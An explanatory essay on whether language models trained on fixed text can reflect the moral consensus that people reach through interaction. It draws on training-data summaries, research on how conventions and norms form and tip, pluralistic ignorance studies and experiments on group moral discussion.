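# Can language models trained on fixed text capture the moral consensus people reach through interaction?

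## The question, and what "capturing" a moral consensus could mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a huge amount of existing writing. Because that writing is full of praise, blame, advice and argument, the model also learns to answer moral questions, such as whether a lie was justified or what a grown child owes a sick parent. People reach their answers by arguing, copying one another, and rewarding or shaming one another, and what they settle on shifts over the years. The question is whether a program that learns mostly from writing can give the answer that a community has reached, or would reach.

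*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts humans, who "derive consensus on value judgments through social interaction", with current models trained on fixed text, which learn to "rigidly replicate their training corpus in isolation". People act, get feedback and adjust, partly to make a good impression. A model has no such history and, according to the paper, often falls back on "safe answers". *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey of training methods, adds that people convey and follow many norms implicitly, so these norms may leave little trace in writing.

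The contrast combines a claim about people, a claim about how developers train models, and a claim that isolation makes models clumsy in unfamiliar situations and easy to trick. Liu and colleagues offer evidence on the last claim. They trained a model on simulated conversations among other models, and it scored better on tests of acceptable behaviour. But none of those tests compared the model's answers with a consensus that an actual group had reached. Liu and colleagues also concede that their method assumes a static view of human norms.

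### How a model learns, and how fixed its text is

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or an opinion as right. The model picks up a moral view to the extent that the view helps it predict what people write.

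A model that has only been pre-trained is not yet an assistant. A University of New Mexico teaching page illustrates this with two versions of one model, each given a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work. The version with only pre-training treats the message as text to continue, because that is all it has learned to do, while the version that has also been through post-training behaves like an assistant.

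In post-training, developers first show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then let it write its own and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). The reward often comes from a separate model trained on people's ratings to approximate their judgement. Some developers also write principles down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They write that the document's content "directly shapes" how Claude behaves, and they expect to revise it.

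Post-training used to be a light finishing step. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, put its current size at hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much as the whole pre-training of leading models four or five years earlier. Many of the example answers come from other models, and during reinforcement learning the model generates the text it learns from. "A corpus of human writing" therefore only roughly describes what shapes a current model. To see how much post-training can do by itself, Hassid and colleagues skipped pre-training and trained models on worked solutions alone. One of these models, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), still scored 51% on a hard programming benchmark. They tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show how far post-training accounts for a model's moral verdicts.

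The text is fixed in that collection stops at some date, and the model's stored knowledge then doesn't change until the next release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, including web pages that the company's crawler gathered from about 2018 to December 2025, and some data from as late as February 2026. The model went on the European market that April. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists data for Claude Opus 5 up to July 2026, the month of its release. Both companies also train on some of their users' conversations, so the training data includes a little live human interaction.

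A model with a late training cutoff can still have thin knowledge of the years just before it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which their answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, although Anthropic had declared a single cutoff of January 2025. Its knowledge of events began to thin nearly two years before it ended. Coverage of recent moral argument presumably thins too, though moral opinions are harder to date than news events.

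However, language models are static only to a degree. They do not stay in service unchanged for long: Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, two months after Opus 5. A deployed model can also often search the web, and it reads the current conversation, so a user can tell it what the village meeting decided last night.

Search helps only when the model recognizes that the answer may have changed, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models can fail to do this. In one test, they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, laxer American limits and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

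Two objections to training on fixed text are easy to confuse. One is that the text is old. Retraining and search both help, and Liu and colleagues suggest web search as a remedy for outdated values. The other is that the model took no part in the arguments that produced the text, and newer text doesn't change that. Whether this matters depends on what we want from the model.

### Judgements, norms, conventions and consensus

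A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, rule or policy is right, wrong, permissible or required, and a person can hold one alone. A social norm is a rule that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), calls these two beliefs empirical and normative expectations. On her account, a person who loses them may stop following the rule without changing their mind about anything else.

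A convention is a solution to a coordination problem that people follow because others do, such as driving on the right. In David Lewis's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) takes as its starting point, another regularity would also have worked, and nobody gains by departing from the established one alone. Social norms typically require more, since keeping a promise or doing one's share of the cleaning often requires some sacrifice even when everyone else complies. Conventions of etiquette can also carry an "ought" (one really ought to send a thank-you note), but breaking one is not necessarily immoral. Much of the research on language models concerns etiquette or public policy, and correctly identifying when a thank-you note is due does not show that a model can also identify when a lie is cruel.

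The remaining distinctions concern groups, and an invented case illustrates them. Five friends hear that an acquaintance has read out a private message at a party. Each privately rates how wrong this was from 0 to 10, and the ratings are 2, 2, 3, 8 and 9. When they talk, one of the two who gave high ratings mentions that the sender had asked for secrecy. The others had not known this or had not thought about it, and the five agree on 7.

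Their average judgement, meaning the mean or majority of what people say separately, was low. The mean is 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8, the median is 3 and the most common rating is 2. Their discussed judgement, the one they hold after talking, is 7. None of the usual averages of the first ratings gives 7. A weighted average could, but the two stern raters would need about three quarters of the total weight, and only the conversation gave a reason to weight them that heavily. The group might have reached the same 7 for a much worse reason if the stern pair had simply been louder.

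A group has a consensus when its members agree and know that they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms describes a 1972 study in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A survey would have shown unanimity, yet the landlords could hardly have acted on an agreement they did not know they had. This kind of mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and it occurs when most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it.

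Lewis's account of convention requires that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, whose definition of a norm appears in the same entry, require only that a significant proportion of the group hold the attitude and that a significant proportion know that a significant proportion holds it. This weaker requirement is enough for consensus here, and the five friends meet it because they agreed aloud. If each had moved to 7 on the way home without telling anyone, they would have had a discussed judgement but no consensus.

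Fixed text can contain the results of conversations. If one of the five people posts online that "we all agreed it was pretty bad", a model trained on the post can repeat that judgment without having taken part in the discussion. So the argument from isolation has to be that too few of these results reach the corpus, that they reach it late, or that a report of an agreement is worth less than reaching one.

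### Four tests

"Capturing" a consensus could mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The most modest sense of "capturing" a consensus is predicting the judgements people hold now. A researcher describes an act to the model, asks how people would rate it, and compares the answer with a survey. For the five friends before their talk, 4.8 would be the correct mean, but nobody's rating was near 5, so a better answer would include the split.

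A model might also have to follow judgements as they change. Smoking in public without asking permission used to be unremarkable and is now unacceptable in many places. A model passes if its answers shift in the same direction as opinion, without too long a delay. Checking this requires surveys from at least two dates. An unchanged model can also start to fail when opinion shifts.

A model could also capture consensus by reproducing what discussion does. Given the five first ratings, it would predict where the group will end up. No model can be expected to predict a single conversation correctly, so the fair test is whether it predicts how often groups move, in which direction and how far, across many groups. There is some reason to think this is hard. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared how a dozen models changed their beliefs and found no clear pattern across them,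 so they cannot all be changing their beliefs as people do.

An accuracy score cannot settle whether a model has the standing to speak for the group. If a model had guessed 7 before the friends sat down, the guess would have been right, but the friends would not yet have agreed to anything. Brennan and his co-authors hold that the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, and it is hard to see how a forecast could do that for people who never accepted it. Zeerak Talat and colleagues have raised a related objection to software that issues moral verdicts.

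A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. One that learned from last year's text may predict this year's survey well but be badly wrong about a survey five years from now. A model updated with a new survey every month will keep up with changes in opinion, but still answer 4.8 when asked what the five friends would conclude together. A model that always answers with the likely result of discussion would misreport what people think today. Standing neither requires accuracy nor follows from it. An elected committee can misjudge public opinion completely and still have the authority to decide.

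### What people think right and what is right

A survey could refute the claim that most people here think it wrong to cheat on taxes, but on most views of morality it could not settle whether cheating on taxes is wrong. Majorities have approved of slavery, for example. Prediction, change and discussion are all tests of description, and a model that passed all three would describe people's moral views very well. Users rarely ask for that description, however. They ask whether something is wrong, and a plain "yes" sounds like a moral verdict even when it is based on little more than patterns in what people have written.

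*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It argues that a society's patterns of language use reflect its values, so a model trained on a balanced range of the society's ways of speaking should come closer to its general outlook. But a model that matches this outlook won't necessarily match the society's moral aspirations, which may go beyond the values reflected in how its members currently talk.

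Some philosophers see a smaller gap between what a society agrees on and what is right. Gilbert Harman held that moral truths result from social convention and hold only relative to it. If he is right, we could largely work out what is right for a society from an accurate account of its conventions. A model would still have to describe the conventions people actually share, and the landlord example shows that averaging their private opinions is not enough.

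Developers do not simply aim for the average opinion. Askell and Carlsmith say that by good values they mean genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not a fixed set of "correct" values. A model that learned from a document like theirs may depart from majority opinion because its developer wanted it to. When an experiment compares a model's answers with a survey, the meaning of a mismatch therefore depends on what the researchers asked the model. A mismatch is an error if they asked "What would most people say?", but it may reflect the values the developer trained in if they asked "Is this wrong?"

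## How shared norms form among people

A group can end up with a shared rule that none of its members planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens norms to a grammar, which also determines what is acceptable although nobody designed it. Researchers have recreated this process with volunteers. The clearest experiments show how agreement on conventions can grow out of many separate encounters, though they don't test anyone's sense of right and wrong.

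### Agreement from pairwise encounters

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had volunteers play a naming game online. In each round the software paired two players, showed them the same picture of a face, and gave them 20 seconds to type a name for it. If the names matched, each player earned 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, unless they had no money to lose. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. The face stayed the same for the whole game. Nobody knew how many people were playing, and nobody earned anything for getting the whole group to agree.

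These payments reward players for choosing popular names. If a random partner uses a name with probability p, choosing that name earns an average of 0.50p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 dollars per round, so it makes money only if more than a third of partners use it. Players therefore have a reason to switch to the name they encounter most often, and each player who switches raises the average payoff of that name for the others.

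The researchers varied which players could meet. In one arrangement, each player met only the two nearest players on each side. In another, each had four fixed partners chosen at random from the group. In the third, anyone could meet anyone. The groups had 24 or 48 players, except for one group of 96 in the third arrangement.

Only the groups that mixed freely settled on a single name. On average, the most popular name reached 96% of players in those groups, compared with 30% in the neighbour arrangement and 33% in the random one. Players with fixed partners did better at first, and in some groups half the pairs were matching by the fourth round. But this early success made them stick to their local name, and the group split into camps. Players in the mixing groups kept failing to match, so they continued to adjust their choices. In the groups of 24, one name passed 60% by round 12, and everyone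 was using it by round 22. The group of 96 took about as long to agree.

Interviewing all 24 players beforehand would not have revealed which name would win. They entered more than 24 different names, and none had an advantage. The result depended on the order in which players met and on who could meet whom. The split in the other arrangements might not have lasted, however. The games ended after a few dozen rounds, and Centola and Baronchelli's simulations suggest that neighbour networks eventually converge, in a time that grows with the square of the group's size.

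A recent study suggests that a convention is specific to the people who formed it together. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs playing a colour-matching game settled on an arbitrary ranking of colours. When an experienced player then got an inexperienced partner, the new pair formed a convention faster, but it did not reproduce the experienced player's old ranking.

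### How a minority overturns a convention

Once everyone uses the same name, anyone who abandons it alone loses money, so the convention should be very stable. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many determined people it takes to overturn such a convention. They recruited 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name. They then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever it cost them.

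These confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25% of the total. A few players switched from time to time, but by the last round only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the five groups where the share was between 25% and 31%, a majority adopted the new name every time. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

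A quarter of the group is enough because players could not count the whole group and see that the old name was still the better choice. Centola and colleagues modelled them as people who remember about their last twelve rounds and pick the name that would have worked best in those. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, the chance that at least seven of a player's last twelve partners came from that minority is about 1.4%. If the minority is 15%, the chance is about 0.07%, or twenty times lower. A player who has such a run switches, and the others then meet the new name more often. If enough players switch early, this leads more of them to switch. Otherwise, the early switchers drift back to the old name.

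The 25% figure comes from this game, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect it to be universal. In their model, it rises when people remember more rounds, though it stays well below half. Earlier estimates for real conventions ranged from 10% to 40%. More importantly, nobody in the experiment cared which name won. A bias towards the established name raised the tipping point only slightly in the model, but no participant had a religious or emotional reason to defend that name, as people often do in disputes about sex or money. So the experiment supports the existence of tipping points much better than it supports any particular number for moral change.

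### Bicchieri's conditions

The wish to match others cannot explain why people follow norms that cost them something. Bicchieri's explanation is a preference that depends on her two kinds of expectation. She states it exactly in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of the population

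- knows that the rule exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and
- prefers to follow it in such situations, on condition that they believe that enough others follow it (the empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (the normative expectation).

That is enough for some people. Others must also believe that the people who expect them to comply want them to do so and may reward or punish them.

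The norm exists as long as enough people have this conditional preference, but people follow it only when enough of them also believe the conditions hold. A norm can therefore exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They hunted alone so they would not have to share, and mended their roofs at night so nobody could offer help and expect something back. They never broke their norms of sharing and returning favours, because they avoided every situation in which the norms applied.

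In a hypothetical example of how a norm collapses, ten colleagues share a coffee machine and put a coin in a box for each cup. Each would be slightly better off drinking for free, but if nobody paid, the coffee would soon run out. All ten think everyone should pay, and each prefers to pay as long as the others do.

One Friday the box is nearly empty because the manager has taken the coins to buy beans. The colleagues don't know this and conclude that most people have stopped paying. They still think people should pay, but none of them wants to be the only one who does, so they stop too, and a week later the box is empty because nobody has paid. They had lost the empirical expectation that others would pay, and their false belief came true because they acted on it.

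Now suppose that the coins keep coming in, but a few jokes over lunch give everyone the impression that nobody minds who pays. The empirical expectation still holds for the moment, but the normative one is gone. Because the free cup is as tempting as before, on Bicchieri's account the colleagues stop paying in this case too.

Her comparison of two kinds of people explains why both expectations matter so much. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and receive points accordingly:

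| What the person and the other do | Person's points | Rank if the person cares only about points | Rank if the person follows a norm of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Person cooperates, other defects | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Person defects, other cooperates | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Both defect | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

Someone who cares only about points does better by defecting, whatever the other person does. A norm follower prefers to cooperate if the other person cooperates and defect if they defect. Two norm followers are therefore in much the same position as two players of the naming game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

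Bicchieri also allows people to differ in how many others count as "enough", which can make a norm fragile. Suppose that one of the ten colleagues always pays, the next pays if at least one other person does, the next if at least two do, and so on up to the last, who pays only if all nine others do. While all ten pay, everyone's condition is met. But if the colleague who always pays is replaced by someone who never does, the one who needs nine others stops paying, then the one who needs eight, and so on until nobody pays. In an office where everyone needed five others, the remaining nine would keep paying after the same replacement, even if people in the two offices had identical opinions about whether one ought to pay for coffee.

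This account does not cover all of morality, and Bicchieri doesn't intend it to. She separates social norms from moral rules, which people may follow regardless of what they expect others to do or think. If someone would refuse to betray a friend even where everybody did it and nobody minded, they are not following a social norm in her sense.

### Punishment by people with nothing at stake

Some people follow norms only because others might punish them for breaking them, and punishing uses up time, money or goodwill. If only victims punished violations, a group could enforce few norms, because many violations hurt nobody in particular. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested whether bystanders would pay to punish unfairness towards someone else.

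In one experiment, a player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none and no say. A bystander had 50 points and could spend them to punish the giver, who lost three points for each point spent. The players were students in Zurich who stayed anonymous and played only once, so a bystander had nothing to gain by punishing, not even a reputation. The instructions avoided the word "punish". Before learning what the giver had done, the bystander stated how many points to spend for each possible gift.

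Of the 22 bystanders, roughly 60% punished gifts of less than half, and they punished smaller gifts more severely. When the giver kept everything, they spent 14 points on average, which reduced the giver's total by 42 points to 58. An equal split would have left the giver with 50, so punishment removed most, but not all, of the profit from selfishness. Recipients' guesses about how much bystanders would punish did not differ significantly from what the bystanders chose. Strangers who had never spoken evidently shared an idea of what deserved punishment, which is close to what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation.

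In a second game, up to about 60% of bystanders also punished people who failed to cooperate. In further experiments, people hurt by a violation punished it much more heavily than bystanders did.

Later work complicates the idea that bystanders punish to enforce norms. In a similar game with 170 participants, *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* reports that 51% punished a giver who shared nothing, but 14% also punished one who shared equally, which no fairness norm explains. When participants could compensate the recipient instead, about 70% did so after the smallest gifts. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* found that bystanders punished more often and more heavily when their punishment was open than when it was hidden, which suggests that some punish partly to send a message.

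The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some norms have no sanctions, and that people often comply even when there is almost no chance of being caught. It suggests that sanctions may matter most while a norm is new, and that people later follow it by default, even when away from the group that taught it to them.

### When people misjudge one another

People cannot see each other's expectations, so they infer them from what others do and say in public, and these inferences can be badly wrong. If people hide an opinion because they fear disapproval, others see only the conformity and mistake it for conviction. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it also occurred among the landlords. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community dislike wearing the veil, but each takes the other women's veils as a sign of deep faith and may think she is the exception.

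In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured how men in Saudi Arabia misjudged each other's views on women working, and then tried to correct the misperception. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and invited them in groups of 30 from the same area, so that the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three quarters guessed too low.

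The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every participant then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. About 32% of the men who had seen the figure chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. Seeing the figure increased sign-ups only among men who had underestimated the others' support.

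Three to five months later, the survey company telephoned the men again and reached about three quarters of them. Among wives of men who had not seen the figure, 6% had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had been interviewed for one. Among wives of men who had seen it, the shares were about 16% and 6%. The study was too small to establish whether more of the informed men's wives had found work. The informed men also still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working than the other men did.

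Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether men were just giving respectable answers. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% agreed with the statement about women's work, and 92% underestimated how many others did. Half of the men also answered in a way that hid their individual views. They reported only how many statements on a list they supported, and some lists included the one about women's work. Comparing the lists with and without that statement put support at 80%, almost the same as when men were asked directly.

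In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work as interviewers, either by telephone from home or in a shopping mall for 20% more pay. The company told a random group of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. The share who chose the mall rose from 18% to about 33%, and more of them also turned up to do the work.

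The Saudi results probably show a change in behaviour with no change in opinion. The main evidence for this is that the effect was about as large among the men who had supported women's work from the start, who had no objection to give up. But the researchers didn't ask the men for their opinion again after giving them the figure, so some opponents may have changed their minds.

The misperception also does not explain everything. Even among the informed men, about two thirds took the gift card, although many of their wives already worked, mostly from home. Agreeing that women should be "allowed" to work is a fairly weak commitment. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that students underestimate support for women working. But on questions about how women's work affects the family, the pattern was markedly different.

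Neighbours who knew each other may not have noticed that they agreed because they seldom discussed the subject. In another national survey, many men said they rarely or very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives. On average, misperceptions were very large among men who rarely discussed it and very small among those who often did. Talking may have corrected their beliefs, but men who already knew that others agreed may also have found the subject easier to raise.

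### When a court changes the perceived norm

People also infer what others think from what institutions do. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage throughout the United States. They surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling, asking about their own attitudes and what they thought other Americans believed. Right after the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the shift in perceptions was still present weeks later and occurred regardless of political ideology.

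Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 participants, telling some that experts expected the court to allow same-sex marriage and others that experts expected the opposite. Both the perceived norm and personal attitudes moved towards acceptance when a favourable ruling seemed likely. After the real ruling, however, personal attitudes did not change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that people's opinions are harder to change because they are tied to their other views, such as religious ones. That could explain the survey result, but it does not explain the shift in attitudes in the experiment.

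The celebrations that followed the ruling, rather than the ruling itself, may have changed people's perceptions. People could take the parades, wedding photographs and a White House lit in rainbow colours as signs of public support. The same research group was able to separate the two explanations in 2022, when a draft of the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion leaked. Personal opinions again did not change, but people now thought that more Americans supported legal abortion, although the court was moving against it. The shift was about half as large as the one in 2015. In *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, the researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to the public reaction than to the decision, and in 2022 protest was a prominent part of that reaction.

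### The same opinions, a different norm

A norm thus depends partly on what people believe about each other. Suppose that in each of two towns, 80 of 100 residents privately see nothing wrong with unmarried couples living together. In one town, everyone believes that about 80 residents hold this view, and couples live together openly. In the other, everyone believes that only 30 do, so couples hide it and landlords turn them away. A survey of private judgements would find the same 80% in both towns, but a visitor who observed only what people did and said in public would conclude that the residents of the two towns held opposite moral views.

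If a newspaper published the survey and people believed it, the second town could come to resemble the first within weeks, without any resident changing their mind about what is right. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour are especially prone to this. They may last longer than other norms because nobody sees how many people break them, but may decay quickly once the numbers become public.

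The delay can also be long. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler warn in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is hard to tell whether a society's current norms still reflect its attitudes or lag behind them. They studied this problem in a large laboratory experiment, reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. In the experiment, people's preferences shift gradually, but pressure to conform holds the old norm in place until the group reaches a tipping threshold.

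Predicting a group's norms therefore also requires asking people what they think the others think. In the second town, a language model that had learned the residents' private opinions perfectly would predict that hardly anyone would mind, but a young couple would still have trouble finding a flat.

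## What group discussion does to moral judgements

The men in Riyadh changed what they did after learning what their neighbours thought, apparently without changing their own opinions. Conversation can also change the opinions themselves, because it brings up reasons and facts that people had not considered. But it also makes disagreement awkward, so some people give way without agreeing. Psychologists dispute how much each effect matters in moral questions, and their experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on who is talking and under what rules.

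### Three accounts of what changes a moral judgement

*The emotional dog and its rational tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that moral judgements usually come from quick, automatic reactions, and that people look for reasons only afterwards. Haidt's "social intuitionist" model also describes how a judgement spreads. For example, Anna hears about an act, feels at once that it is wrong, and then thinks of reasons for her verdict. When she tells Ben, her reasons may set off a new reaction in him, and her verdict alone may also sway him. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement alone or reconsider one in private, but he thinks this is rare.

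A well-known story in this research is about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception, and enjoy it. Many people condemn them, raise objections that the story has already ruled out, and still condemn them after running out of objections.

Hugo Mercier agrees that people who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already believe. His theory with Dan Sperber explains this by proposing that reasoning evolved for arguing with others. People are lazy and one-sided when they make their own case but much more demanding when they judge someone else's, so a group that disagrees can catch mistakes that its members would miss alone. On this view, good arguments should beat bad ones fairly often, and the people they convince should stay convinced after the group breaks up. On Haidt's view, a friend's look of disgust might persuade someone as well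 as an argument would.

A third possibility is plain conformity. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch showed that people would sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing several actors give it. Kundu and Cummins (2013) used the same method with moral dilemmas. Depending on the majority's view, participants became more willing to accept acts that people usually reject, or less willing to accept acts that people usually allow (reviewed in Keshmirian, 2021, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*).

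Other experiments also show that this pressure can affect moral judgements. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, found conformity even on moral norms, especially when people strongly felt the presence of others. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska ran a similar test with 120 people on Zoom and found conformity on half of the dilemmas.

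People may conform because they take the majority's opinion as evidence, or just to avoid standing out. Researchers can test which by asking them again in private, but the results conflict. Keshmirian describes one experiment in which private attitudes followed a publicly announced majority, and another in which people adjusted their public answers to suit an observer but kept their private ones. The majority's influence may also depend on which view it holds. In a further experiment, participants shifted towards the majority when they learned that most people opposed harming someone for the greater good, but not when they learned that most people favoured it.

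### How groups of three settle a moral dispute

In conformity experiments, the majority's view is usually fixed in advance and participants don't discuss it. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) let people talk freely. They ran one experiment with the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (1,096 groups of three) and another at the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver (194 groups of three). These counts exclude incomplete groups.

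A speaker read out short stories. Each person had 30 seconds to rate how acceptable the act in the story was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt about that rating. The Buenos Aires audience judged four acts:

- the brother and sister having sex
- parents smothering their crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill the whole family
- a couple ending a pregnancy in the 20th week, where this was legal and safe
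- researchers deleting a seemingly self-aware computer program after it had asked them not to

The Vancouver audience judged the last of these and a company that lets parents choose a child's height, intelligence and other traits. Opinions were far apart. Depending on the story, between 34% and 56% of people chose either 0 or 10.

The groups then had up to two minutes per story to agree on a number. If they could not, they wrote an X. The speakers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the stories again in private.

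Most groups reached consensus. Navajas and colleagues do not state an overall rate, but one of their tests covers 9,498 individual ratings from groups that reached consensus and 3,549 from groups that did not. That puts the rate in Buenos Aires at about 73%, which seems high for two-minute conversations about incest and abortion. People apparently don't expect this much agreement. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs tried to agree on how right or wrong something was, and they succeeded more often than other participants expected when they imagined such conversations.

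Groups agreed less often the further apart their members started. In both experiments, they also agreed more often when the middle member started halfway between the other two (ratings of 0, 5 and 10, for example) than when that member started close to one of them (0, 1 and 10). This fits the idea that groups settle disputes by mediation, with the member in the middle bringing the other two together. If they settled disputes by majority, the 0, 1 and 10 group should find it easier to agree, because two members are already close and can pull the third towards them.

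Part of this difference may have nothing to do with mediation. The researchers also had 98 students rate the Buenos Aires stories twice without discussing them, and combined them into imaginary groups of three. Ratings drifted slightly towards the middle, and the balanced groups converged a little more than the lopsided ones. But drift cannot explain everything, because only 13% of students with an extreme rating changed it, compared with 46% of people who had discussed the story.

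The confidence ratings also fit mediation. People with moderate ratings were less confident on average than people with extreme ones, but 29% of those who chose a 5 rated their confidence at 8 or higher. Navajas and colleagues call these people "confident grays". Groups reached agreement more often when the member with the middle rating was confident and when the member who objected most to the act was unsure. Groups in Buenos Aires also agreed more often when the member who approved most was unsure, but this made no clear difference in Vancouver.

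The middle member also had the most influence on the number the group wrote down, and more so when confident. Neither a simple average of the three ratings nor an average weighted by confidence reproduced this. In groups that agreed, the members with the highest and lowest ratings moved towards each other in their later private ratings, so the agreement was not just politeness. There was no sign of this in groups that failed to agree.

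People's confidence was not assigned experimentally, so the presence of a confident moderate may partly reflect something else that helps groups agree, such as knowing the subject well. Hundreds of small groups reached agreement, but on different numbers, so the audience as a whole did not converge. For abortion, the average private rating moved only from 5.0 to 4.7, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, rose from 3.9 to 4.2. It also rose slightly for two of the other three stories.

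### Are groups more utilitarian than their members?

Mediation describes how a group closes a gap between its members' views, but it does not favour any particular moral view. Other researchers have looked for a shift towards one. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) used dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Psychologists call approving of such a choice utilitarian and insisting on the rule deontological. In one story, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores the evidence to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs.

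In the first of the two experiments described in Keshmirian's thesis, 73 people in Munich, in 16 groups of four or five, privately rated how acceptable 16 such decisions were, from 1 to 7. Each group then took up to three minutes to discuss each of eight decisions and agree on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private. The groups rated the utilitarian decisions as more acceptable than their members had before the discussion, but when the members were alone again, they returned to roughly their original ratings.

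Keshmirian had considered three ways in which discussion might affect the ratings:

- People might try to look virtuous in front of others, which should make groups less utilitarian, because others tend to trust people who keep to moral rules.
- They might reason better together, which should make groups more utilitarian and also change what members think afterwards.
- They might find breaking a rule less upsetting in company, which should make groups more utilitarian only while they are together.

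The results of the first experiment fitted the last of these explanations best. The second experiment tested it more directly by measuring anxiety. In it, 70 people in 15 groups met on Zoom to discuss eight of the decisions. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in the groups, then fell to 4.01 when people rated alone again. Anxiety was lower after the group discussion than after the first private ratings.

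This is only limited support for the stress explanation. The shift was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the later private ratings did not differ reliably from either the group ratings or the original ones. Anxiety also fell further once people were alone again, but their ratings did not rise. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the discussion carried over, but does not explain why it stopped affecting their judgement. People may also have been getting used to the task.

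Another group of researchers had already found a shift in the same direction. In Curseu, Fodor and colleagues' *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, 221 people decided on ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups, and discussion led to more utilitarian decisions. (Groups of language models shift too, but by other routes, as Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*.)

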